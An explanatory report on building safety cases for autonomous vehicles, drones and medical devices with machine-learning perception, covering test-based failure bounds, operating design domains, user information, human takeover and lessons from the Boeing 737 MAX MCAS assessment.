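# Operating limits, user information and interface design as safety evidence for autonomous systems with machine-learning functions

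## What the safety case has to show, and the part played by limits, information and interface

An autonomous system makes operational decisions without direct human control for all or part of its use. Some have run for decades. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the movement of trains. Cars on public roads, drones, ships and medical devices operate in less controlled conditions. Many also depend on machine-learning (ML) functions, typically to recognise objects in camera images. These functions learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer.

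Many industries use a safety case to help decide whether a system is safe enough to enter service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one. For road vehicles, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, with a safety-case approach at its core, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The May draft set no fixed test procedures and instead had makers submit claims, arguments and supporting evidence for an authority or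 designated assessor to review, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

Nobody can show that an ML function never fails, so part of the safety argument has to rest on the system's operating arrangements. These are its operating limits, which define where it may operate; its user information, which is what the maker tells users; and its human-machine interface (HMI), which lets people supervise the system or take over from it.

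### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or of some part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim made without support.

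In an invented example, engineers must show that an automatic train door does not injure passengers. That claim is too vague for any single test to support, so they break it into three sub-claims: the rubber edge senses any obstruction thicker than 10 millimetres, the controller reopens the door within half a second of that signal, and no other component can drive the door shut. Bench tests support the first sub-claim, program analysis and timing measurements support the second, and a wiring review supports the third. The argument is that the door cannot trap anybody if it always senses an obstruction and reopens, and nothing else can close it.

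A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. A coat strap thinner than 10 millimetres is what Bloomfield and colleagues call a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the top claim is false. If the engineers ran the bench tests only on new rubber, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true of a ten-year-old door but the tests are weak grounds for believing it. The engineers must answer each defeater with further evidence or accept it openly.

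A safety case applies only to the "stated use in a stated environment" in its definition. McDermid and colleagues observe that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may present different hazards from a physically identical one in a factory. The maker therefore cannot reuse the factory safety case for the home.

### Why testing cannot rule out failure in an ML function

An engineer responsible for a train door can point to the line of code that reopens it, the requirement that line fulfils and the test that exercises it. The usual design argument builds on this by listing the failure modes, or ways the function can behave dangerously, and showing that the design excludes each one or makes it rare enough. Engineers know what to list because conventional hardware obeys physical laws and conventional software obeys logical ones. No comparable theory exists for learned functions, according to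 Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an April 2024 seminar of industrial and academic experts.

The first difficulty is specifying the inputs. Paterson and colleagues note that a single high-definition video frame holds more than six million values. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has about fifteen million digits. Nearly all of those frames are noise, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the ones showing, say, a stopped vehicle. It might be a lorry with its lights off, a car on its side, or a trailer with a photograph of a road printed on its doors. Developers therefore replace the detailed specification with a data set of examples, so any case missing from the examples is also missing from the specification.

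An exception applies when the set of possible inputs is finite. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance that compresses a lookup table containing the correct answer for every state on a fixed grid. Engineers run the network at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong, so that the network and the stored corrections together are provably right over the whole grid. This method does not work for a camera on a public road, because there is no such grid of inputs to check.

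A second obstacle is that requirements do not map onto parts of a network. An engineer thinks of a stopped car as a thing with wheels and a number plate, while the network computes on patterns of pixels. Troubitsyna and colleagues call this difference a "semantic gap". Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains that when a network labels a cat as a dog, nobody can find the error in the code and correct it, because nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. Developers can retrain the network on more examples, but that produces a different network to test. Mathematical proof offers limited help at present. The seminar's participants thought it unlikely that formal models of neural networks would become feasible, although they reported successful proofs for path planning and decision-making components.

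The remaining option is testing, which covers only a sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose a detector misses a fraction *p* of stopped vehicles. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is smaller than about 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a miss rule out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above roughly one in a thousand. A fleet that met 10,000 stopped vehicles a year could still miss about ten of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so thirty video frames of the same parked lorry provide much less evidence than thirty separate tests.

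The mix of test cases matters as well as their number. In an example from Wiesbrock, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the proportions measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the accuracy a customer in Germany should expect. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats there at about 3 to 4, so the true figure would be 90.7%.

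A detection rate is meaningful only for a given operational design domain (ODD), the full set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore requires developers to draw their test data from a well-defined and validated ODD, and the surrounding system to ensure that the ML function receives only inputs from within it. If either condition fails, the measured rate no longer supports the claim, so the test evidence depends on operating limits even before they are considered as a safety measure.

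### Breakdown, and poor performance with nothing broken

Road-vehicle engineers use separate standards for hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without them. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera losing power. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers hazards that arise when the system is free of such faults. For example, a camera function that overlooks a grey trailer in drizzle may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 singles out functions that use machine learning as a case where these hazards are particularly relevant.

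The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can lie in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. The weakness does no harm until it is activated by a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The developers can make the detector more accurate, and they can also keep the function away from its triggering conditions, which is the purpose of an operating limit.

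Poor performance is harder to detect in operation than a fault. A self-test can report a dead camera, but when a detector misses a trailer, its output is the same as for an empty road and no fault code appears. A spare copy of the network would not help, because it would process the same image and miss the same trailer. Paterson and colleagues give further examples from traffic-sign recognition. A detector may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, or it may read a sign correctly but misjudge its location, so that a car stops on the main carriageway of a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

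### A motorway driving feature

This example uses an invented motorway driving feature and illustrative numbers. The feature steers, accelerates and brakes. Its camera uses an ML function, which tests have shown detects stopped vehicles up to 100 metres away in the conditions the test data represent. The driver may look away from the road, for example to read or watch a film, but must resume control within a set time when the car issues an alert called a takeover request.

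This is Level 3 in the driving-automation levels that ISO 21448 reproduces. The system drives and watches the road while a "fallback-ready user" stands by. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout. McDermid and colleagues suggest that systems around Levels 2 and 3 may carry more risk than those at higher levels, which handle their own failures, because people find it difficult to supervise automation and take back control from it. This is their judgement, and they give no accident figures for it. They prefer analysing who does what in a given system to relying on its level.

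The test results justify relying on the camera function only up to 100 metres, although it may well detect a lorry at 180 metres on a clear day. At 130 km/h a car covers 100 metres in 2.8 seconds. A driver absorbed in a film has little chance of looking up, understanding the scene and braking in that time. A takeover request is therefore a poor remedy for a stopped vehicle that the camera detects only at 100 metres, and there will be no request if the camera misses the vehicle altogether. The feature has to brake for stopped vehicles by itself, and it has to run only where 100 metres is enough warning.

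### What each operating arrangement adds to the argument

The same fact about the feature can appear as an operating limit, in user information and in the HMI. Suppose the developers have no evidence that the camera function works in heavy rain. "Not in heavy rain" is then an operating limit, a condition outside which the system must not be used. The page in the owner's handbook that explains this limit is user information, as are labels, warnings, training and advertising. When rain sets in during a journey, the car sounds a chime and flashes a light on the steering wheel. These alerts are part of the HMI, which comprises the displays, alerts, controls and user monitoring through which people and the system exchange information and control.

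The operating limit adds the claim that the system is used only where tests have shown it to work. Without that claim, the detection rate in the test report cannot be applied to the road. McDermid and colleagues, however, consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays inside its intended domain. They ask for a separate argument that it is safe outside that domain, for cases where handing control back to a person is impracticable or unethical. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that companies specify their ODDs inconsistently, which the seminar's experts regarded as a critical problem. An assessor who reads "motorways, good weather" should ask what counts as good weather and how the car measures it.

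User information supports the claim that users know the system's limits and which tasks remain theirs. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motorsport, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones. Some then trust the system too much and pay less attention, while others distrust it and switch it off, losing whatever protection it gave. Under ISO's definitions, a driver who activates a system outside the ODD specified in the manual commits misuse, whether or not the car could have blocked the activation. But a printed warning is evidence only that the maker issued it, and the claim also needs evidence that drivers understood it.

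The safety case for the interface includes the claim that people notice and act when the system stops working or reaches a limit. ISO lists ways this can fail, including inattention, overload and mode confusion, in which a driver believes a function is active when it is off. ISO's worked example is a Level 2 highway assistant with a camera that watches the driver. Harm occurs only if the road-facing sensors produce a wrong trajectory, the driver is inattentive, and the driver-facing camera fails to detect the inattention. These three small probabilities can be multiplied to give a very small one only if the events are independent. Low sun, for instance, could dazzle the driver, the forward camera and the driver-facing camera at the same time.

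None of these claims improves the camera function itself, and safety engineers conventionally rank design improvements above warnings. Each claim also needs its own evidence. For example, detection tests cannot show that drivers read the handbook.

The safety case can rely less on the interface when nobody can take over from the system. Another invented example is a device that photographs the retina and decides, without a doctor reading the image, whether a patient should see a specialist. Its operating limits cover the patient group, the camera model and the operator's training. In the labelling, the maker tells the clinic, for example, that it did not test the device on children. The interface can prompt the operator to repeat a blurred photograph or refer the patient to a doctor. But a wrong "no disease" result from a sharp photograph looks the same as a right one, and the harm may come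 to light only months later. The interface offers almost no protection against this error, so the maker has to rely on the design argument and on restricting the device to patients for whom tests have shown that it works.

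## Dividing each failure mode between design, operating limits and people

If a motorway driving feature can miss a lorry, its maker can add a radar, cap the speed, keep the feature off in bad weather, or rely on the driver to brake. Each choice puts the failure in a different part of the safety case and needs different evidence. Engineers normally begin with the design argument, and the operating arrangements have to cover any risk it doesn't address.

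### What the design argument can establish

The strongest design claim is that a function has no known failure mode within its operating limits. When engineers can run a network on every possible input, as in the collision-avoidance example, this claim is close to proof that none exists. For a camera on a public road, it means only that people looked for failures and found none, so an assessor has to judge how thoroughly they looked.

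More often the claim is a failure rate with an upper bound, such as the limit of about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a miss. To derive it, engineers find the miss rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A bound of 1% requires 300 tests without a miss, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a team with one miss in 3,000 tests can claim a bound of 0.16% instead of 0.1%. If the team retrains the network to fix that miss, the count starts again from zero.

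Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, express such claims as a probability of misclassification per random input. The inputs must be drawn from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a team runs all 3,000 clean tests in daylight, but a fifth of the stopped vehicles on the motorway appear at night. The tests put no bound on the night-time miss rate, which could be 100%, making the overall rate about 20%. The team can repeat the 3,000 tests with 600 of them at night. A clean result would restore the overall bound of 0.1%, although the night-time rate alone could still be 0.5%. Alternatively, the team can restrict the feature to daylight and keep its existing tests.

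A design argument can also be that the function sometimes fails but other parts of the system contain the failure. If the camera misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and a radar detects 99 of every 100 that the camera misses, the car misses one in 100,000. The radar's figure has to come from vehicles that the camera missed, because a vehicle that is hard for one sensor to detect may also be hard for the other. By the rule above, claiming 99% requires 300 camera misses, with the radar detecting the vehicle every time. At one camera miss in 1,000, the car must meet about 300,000 stopped vehicles to produce that many misses.

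Simple logic can contain some failures with less effort. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of a forward-looking sensor that reports a negative distance to the vehicle ahead. The software can reject this value because it is physically impossible. The paper also describes a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values. This kind of check does not catch wrong values that look reasonable.

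### How AMLAS ties the claim to an environment

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is the most detailed public template for the ML part of this argument. Its top claim is that the ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Because the claim includes a description of that environment, test results from dry roads do not support it for wet roads.

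System engineers and developers define the component's requirements in two steps. In one example, the engineers first require the component to identify pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. A network cannot be trained or tested against a requirement in that form, so the developers then turn it into a condition on bounding boxes, the rectangles that the network draws round objects. Each box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

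AMLAS covers only the component. It assumes that the system engineers have allocated the right requirements to it, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that allocation. The allocation may already depend on people. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to take human oversight into account, and mention a cancer-screening system whose requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician checks its output. A developer who expects close checking may accept more errors from the network. But people tend to defer to a machine's output (automation bias). If the clinicians do, the requirement was too weak from the start, and testing the network against it cannot reveal the problem.

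### The ranking of measures

Makers must consider remedies in a set order rather than pick the cheapest. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, designers first try to remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself. They then add guards and other protective devices, and finally inform users about the risk that remains. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, uses the same order. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act also starts with design, followed by mitigation and control measures, then information and training.

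The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E has a longer list. According to *System Safety*, from the acquisition guide AcqNotes, engineers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise work through alternatives in order of decreasing effectiveness. The standard reserves its lowest probability level, F, for hazards that are no longer present. Slides on the standard from NDIA, a US defence industry association, say that no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a mishap to that level. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* adds that, without a specific waiver, a written warning cannot be the only measure against a hazard in the two worst severity categories. It also says that procedures and training are vulnerable to human error and staff turnover.

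An operating limit's place in this ranking depends on how it is applied. The limit "not in heavy rain" works as a protective device if the car measures the rain and blocks automated driving when the rain is too heavy. If the limit appears only in the handbook, it is information, and the maker can claim much less risk reduction from it.

How much less was disputed in Europe. CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the European edition of the medical standard, kept the international text unchanged but added annexes on its relationship to EU law. The certification body BSI explains that these annexes listed "content deviations", places where the standard did not meet the EU directives. According to a summary of one deviation by LRQA, another certification body, manufacturers may not credit any additional risk reduction to information given to users. A manufacturer who adds only a label, or a warning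 in the instructions, therefore cannot lower the risk score.

*Risk mitigation through information*, from the consultancy Johner Institute, replies that no general ban exists, since EU law and ISO 14971 both specify which types of measure makers may use and in what order. It separates warnings on the device, instructions for correct use, statements about residual risk, and training. Separating instructions from statements about residual risk resolves much of the dispute. If the maker of the retina-photographing device tells a clinic that it misses one case in fifty, this discloses a residual risk but prevents none of the misses. An instruction to repeat blurred photographs can prevent wrong results if operators follow it. The contents list that DIN, the German standards body, provides for guidance on medical risk management has separate headings for "information for safety" and "disclosure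 of residual risk".

Team-NB (2017), an association of the bodies that assess medical devices for the European market, objected that a strict reading of the EU requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" gave manufacturers no point at which to stop and might restrict patients' access to safe and affordable devices. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, the 2019 revision removed an earlier annex that had caused much of the conflict with the directives.

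For a safety case, the sensible position lies between the two readings, with credit for instructions based on their measured effect. If a study shows that operators repeat nine out of ten blurred photographs when instructed to, the maker can claim that rate for similar operators.

### Choosing a remedy for each failure mode

The ranking gives an order of preference but does not settle what to do about a particular failure. York's guidance for whole systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, updated in July 2026), sets out a procedure for this. Because a system can meet all its safety requirements and still do something else that is dangerous, analysts search the design for hazardous failures at each level of detail, from the whole vehicle down to its components.

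For each failure it finds, the team can change the design, derive an additional safety requirement, constrain where and how the system operates, or combine these measures. For each failure, the safety case then needs a separate claim that the chosen measures are sufficient. After a design change, the team repeats the search because the change may have introduced new failures.

In one SACE example, a robot in an office building may fail to detect translucent walls, and the proposed remedy is a second sensor of a different type. In another, a passenger shuttle uses cameras to measure its distance from the footpath. The cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the path. The guidance does not specify a remedy for the shuttle, but the maker could add a sensor that sunlight does not affect, require the shuttle to detect glare and slow down, or suspend the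 service on certain streets when the sun is low.

Analysts can find such failures with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. They go through the system with a list of guidewords such as "more", "less" and "late", and ask what each would mean for a given function. Molloy and McDermid adapt the list to perception. "No" means that the system fails to identify an object, and "as well as" means that it identifies an object that is not there. They add "intermittent" for an object that the system identifies in some images but not others. SACE suggests "erroneous but credible" for wrong information that looks right.

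Whether a deviation is dangerous depends on how the rest of the system handles it. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which a cloud formation appears as a crossing truck. They consider this unlikely to be hazardous because the false image disappears as the car moves on. They contrast it with the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle repeatedly changed its classification of her and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. With each change, the software discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes instead of across the road. A design that kept this record would have limited the harm from unstable classification, even with the same network.

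The table below applies these guidewords to the invented motorway feature. The remedies and all figures are illustrative.

| Guideword and failure | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No: the camera misses a stopped lorry | Design mitigation: add a radar and brake if either sensor reports a vehicle. Constraint: cap the speed | The driver may be reading, and a lorry that the car has missed triggers no takeover request |
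| As well as: the camera reports a vehicle that is not there, and the car brakes hard | Derived safety requirement: at most one false hard braking per million kilometres | The car behind is in danger before the driver can cancel the braking |
| As well as: the camera takes the hard shoulder for a lane | Design mitigation: steer only into lanes that a stored map confirms | The camera's output looks normal, so the car needs a second source to expose the error |
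| Intermittent: worn lane markings come and go | Derived safety requirement: issue a takeover request and hold the lane for ten seconds meanwhile | The car can detect the loss by itself, and the driver has some time |
| Less: the camera detects fewer vehicles in heavy rain than are there | Constraint: no use in heavy rain | The developers have no test evidence for heavy rain, and the car can measure rain |

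Reducing missed vehicles can increase false braking, and the reverse. Suppose the camera misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, the radar misses one in 100, and the misses are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle misses one in 100,000, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If the engineers require both sensors to agree, the car has fewer false alarms but misses about 1.1% of stopped vehicles, which is worse than the camera alone. They therefore have to reduce the false alarms within each sensor. Repeating the search is also useful here, because the radar that detects the lorry may bring new false alarms from overhead sign gantries. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing that the car meets the requirement would take about three million kilometres without a false hard braking.

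Only the worn markings are left to the driver, because the car can detect that it has lost them, the danger develops over seconds, and the correct response (take the wheel and steer) is obvious. During the ten-second handover, the car must still hold its lane without the markings, perhaps using the map and the crash barrier, and it must reach a safer state by itself if nobody responds. The safety case must then also show, through tests with drivers, that ordinary drivers can resume control within ten seconds.

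### An assumed response: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did not use machine learning, but its safety assessment made the same kind of division. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. A high reading from either of the two sensors could activate it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

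The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and without exceptional skill, immediately trim away the extra force on the control column, and follow their memorised procedures. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), permitted such assumptions. The rating determined the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training, so optimistic assumptions about pilots led directly to a less demanding standard for the design.

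Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the causes of an activation, such as a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and the crews received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

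In October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 the two sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines flight differed by 59 degrees. Flight data suggest that the crew used the correct switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches were apparently no longer in the cut-out position when MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

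A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They cut off the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return, cut it off again and landed safely. Even so, the NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume an immediate and correct crew response to a failure should examine every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA for validated methods of testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. There has been some progress since then. FAA (2022) responded to a committee that wanted operators to be told the assumptions behind safety assessments and to give feedback to validate them.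 The FAA then issued a new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and its revised guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying assumptions. GAMA, an aircraft makers' association, published a method for predicting crew errors in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024).

The developers of the motorway feature could repeat Boeing's mistake if they tested the takeover for worn lane markings by deleting the markings from a clear, dry road in a driving simulator. On a real motorway, the camera is more likely to lose worn markings in rain or low sun, when the driver is also struggling to see and the car may be issuing other alerts. The developers would learn little from the simulator test about how drivers respond to a failure they are supposed to cover.

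### Reliance on a driver that nobody has written down

Boeing recorded its assumptions, but a team automating a car may depend on the driver without knowing it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, trace this problem to the way engineers rate hazards under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults. The rating combines the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation, and controllability, which is the share of ordinary users who can prevent harm when the failure occurs. Good controllability lowers the integrity required of a component. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, the required level drops from D, the strictest, to B if almost every driver can prevent the harm.

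The brakes, lights and steering of an ordinary car passed their safety analysis partly because it assumed that a competent driver would respond to failures. Koopman, Kane and Black note that drivers press harder on the pedal when the brakes lose power assistance, control the car after a tyre blowout, and steer to a stop by ambient light when the headlights go out. If nobody is driving, the automation has to do all of this. A company that adds an automation kit to another company's car may not have access to the original analysis, and so may not know which of the driver's tasks its kit has to perform.

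They ask the team to obtain or reconstruct every such assumption, and either show that the automation can do what the driver would have done or find another argument. Where the original analysis is unavailable, they recommend that the team both analyse the vehicle's own failures afresh and treat defects reported in comparable production cars as failures that can happen. These defects include sudden acceleration, a significant lag in braking, and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

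*Controllability and Driving Automation* points out that removing human intervention from the existing ratings leads to strict integrity requirements even for parts that contribute nothing to the automation. These requirements make development more expensive and the parts harder to reuse.

The motorway feature falls between the two cases because its driver drives only some of the time. Suppose the brakes lose power assistance while the driver is watching a film. The original analysis assumes that the driver's foot is already near the pedal and can press harder, but the foot may be far from the pedal while the feature is active. The maker must either provide the braking force in another way or hold the brake system to the stricter rating, even though the original assumption holds whenever the driver is driving.

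## Setting operating limits from the evidence

Before the motorway feature can go on sale with the limit "not in heavy rain", its developers have to decide how many millimetres an hour count as heavy. Developers set such a limit in five steps. They list the conditions that could affect the system, match each condition to training data and test results, set the limit where the evidence ends, tighten it by a margin, and check that the car or its user can tell when conditions reach the limit.

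In the second step, the developers use the test results to decide whether to include a condition in the limits. A network trained on images taken at dusk may well work at dusk, but without tests at dusk the developers have no miss rate to put in the safety case. If they test at dusk a network that was not trained on such images, they will have a miss rate, though probably a poor one.

The table applies the steps to the motorway feature. All figures are illustrative.

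| Condition | Where the evidence ends | Limit with margin | How the car observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 mm per hour | 3 mm per hour | Rain sensor on the windscreen |
| Daylight | Sun 3° above the horizon | Sun 5° above the horizon | Clock and satellite position |
| Fog | Visibility of 200 m | Visibility of 250 m | Fading of lane markings with distance |
| Air temperature | 2 °C | 4 °C | Outside thermometer |
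| Road | Mapped motorways without roadworks | The same | Stored map, which does not show new roadworks |

The last row fails the fifth step because the map may be weeks old. The developers need another way for the car to recognise roadworks, such as detecting the signs and cones, and they have to test that too.

Separate limits for each condition also give little information about how the system performs when conditions combine. Five conditions at three levels each give 243 combinations, so 3,000 tests spread evenly provide about 12 per combination. Twelve tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above roughly 22%. The developers therefore have to decide which combinations matter, such as rain with a low sun, and concentrate their tests on those.

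### Listing the conditions

For road vehicles, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a checklist of operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers everything that stays in place, including the type of road, its lanes, edges and surface, junctions, and temporary structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery although parts of them move. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard also sets a format for describing the operating domain, with rules for including and excluding conditions, making one condition depend on another, and stating boundaries objectively.

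ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in the place where the vehicle will run. The motorway feature's ODD excludes snow, but a car sold in Austria will encounter snow. Comparing the two domains gives the developers a list of conditions that the car will encounter but cannot handle, and each one needs a safety measure. The standard does not cover how to monitor the conditions, so it does not help with the fifth step.

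With a checklist this long, developers may try to describe everything. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that a full catalogue of objects, with their sizes, colours and textures, soon becomes too large to analyse and can lead engineers to build detection abilities that safety does not require. They recommend starting with a coarse description and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows it is needed. They develop the description of the environment together with descriptions of what the system can do by itself and the scenarios it will meet, because a change to any of the three can create a hazard in the others.

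Osborne and Hawkins tried their approach on a robot that delivers small packages in a university building. Their first description of the building listed only rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with their walls, floors and doors. A hazard study then suggested that some objects would be hard for the available sensors to detect, so they added a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container to the description, along with values for the building's lighting. They then tested the chosen sensors on these objects in the laboratory under light of different levels, angles and colour temperatures. No single sensor detected all three objects in every kind of light, so they set a minimum combination of sensors for working in the dark. They acknowledge that they have demonstrated the approach on only one system.

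The right level of detail in a domain definition depends on the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues point out in SACE that "people" is too coarse a category for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. A team that used this category and tested only with adults would have a domain definition that looked complete but no evidence about children.

Developers can also start from a hazard and work back to the conditions that could contribute to it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start with a collision with a pedestrian and use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an event down into its possible causes. They trace missed detection back to rain, fog, snow, the angle of the sun, lighting and the car's own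 speed, and late braking back to a wet, snowy or sandy surface.

Each condition then gets a unit and numerical classes. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 7.7 mm per hour. The classes are aligned with an industry guide to describing domains, so they define the terms precisely but do not show where a particular detector stops working. The motorway feature's limit of 3 mm per hour falls in the moderate rain class. On this scale, a driver who obeyed "not in heavy rain" could use the feature at 5 mm per hour, where its developers have no evidence.

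Engineers disagree about whether the vehicle's own speed belongs in the domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance include it, but Osborne and Hawkins argue that the domain should describe only the system's surroundings and that limits on the system's behaviour are safety requirements. The motorway feature controls its own speed, so its developers can write the speed cap as a design requirement and test it like any other, which they cannot do with rain. Either way, the safety case has to connect the cap to the conditions that justify it.

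### The domain of the whole system and the domain of its ML part

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain (ODD) for what it calls the AI/ML constituent. This constituent is the learned model together with the hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Road-vehicle standards define the ODD for the whole driving system, so an assessor who reads the term in an aviation document should check which level it describes.

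The distinction is useful outside aviation too. For the motorway feature, the domain of the whole car includes motorways, rain and daylight. The camera function receives only images, so its domain has to describe brightness, contrast, blur, dirt on the lens, and the size in pixels of a lorry at 100 metres. When the car leaves a tunnel into sunshine, the image may be almost white for a second, which would put the camera function outside its domain even though the car is still within its own. The developers can widen the camera's domain with more training and tests, have another sensor cover the gap, or exclude tunnels from the car's domain.

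*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the two domains, and proposes a table format for both.

EASA's texts were still changing in 2026. EASA (2026) lists the second issue of its concept paper (March 2024), a formal rule proposal (10 November 2025) and a proposed third issue of the concept paper (3 June 2026). Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second rule proposal would follow during 2026. An applicant who uses these definitions should therefore state which issue they come from. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants in early talks where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

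### The speed limit of the motorway feature

The developers can calculate one limit from measured quantities. The camera function detects stopped vehicles up to 100 metres away, and the car has to stop within that distance. It travels at its full speed *v* during the delay *t* between detection and braking, and then slows at a constant rate *a*. If *d* is the detection distance, the highest speed that allows a stop satisfies:

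*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *d*

Solving for the speed gives:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

If a car detects a stationary lorry at 100 metres, begins braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 5 m/s² on a dry road, the highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time is √(6.25 + 1,000) − 2.5, or 29.2 metres per second (about 105 km/h). On a wet road the tyres grip less, and braking at 3.5 m/s² lowers the limit to 24.8 metres per second (about 89 km/h). At 130 km/h, which some motorways allow, the car would need 148 metres to stop on a dry road and would hit the lorry at about 79 km/h.

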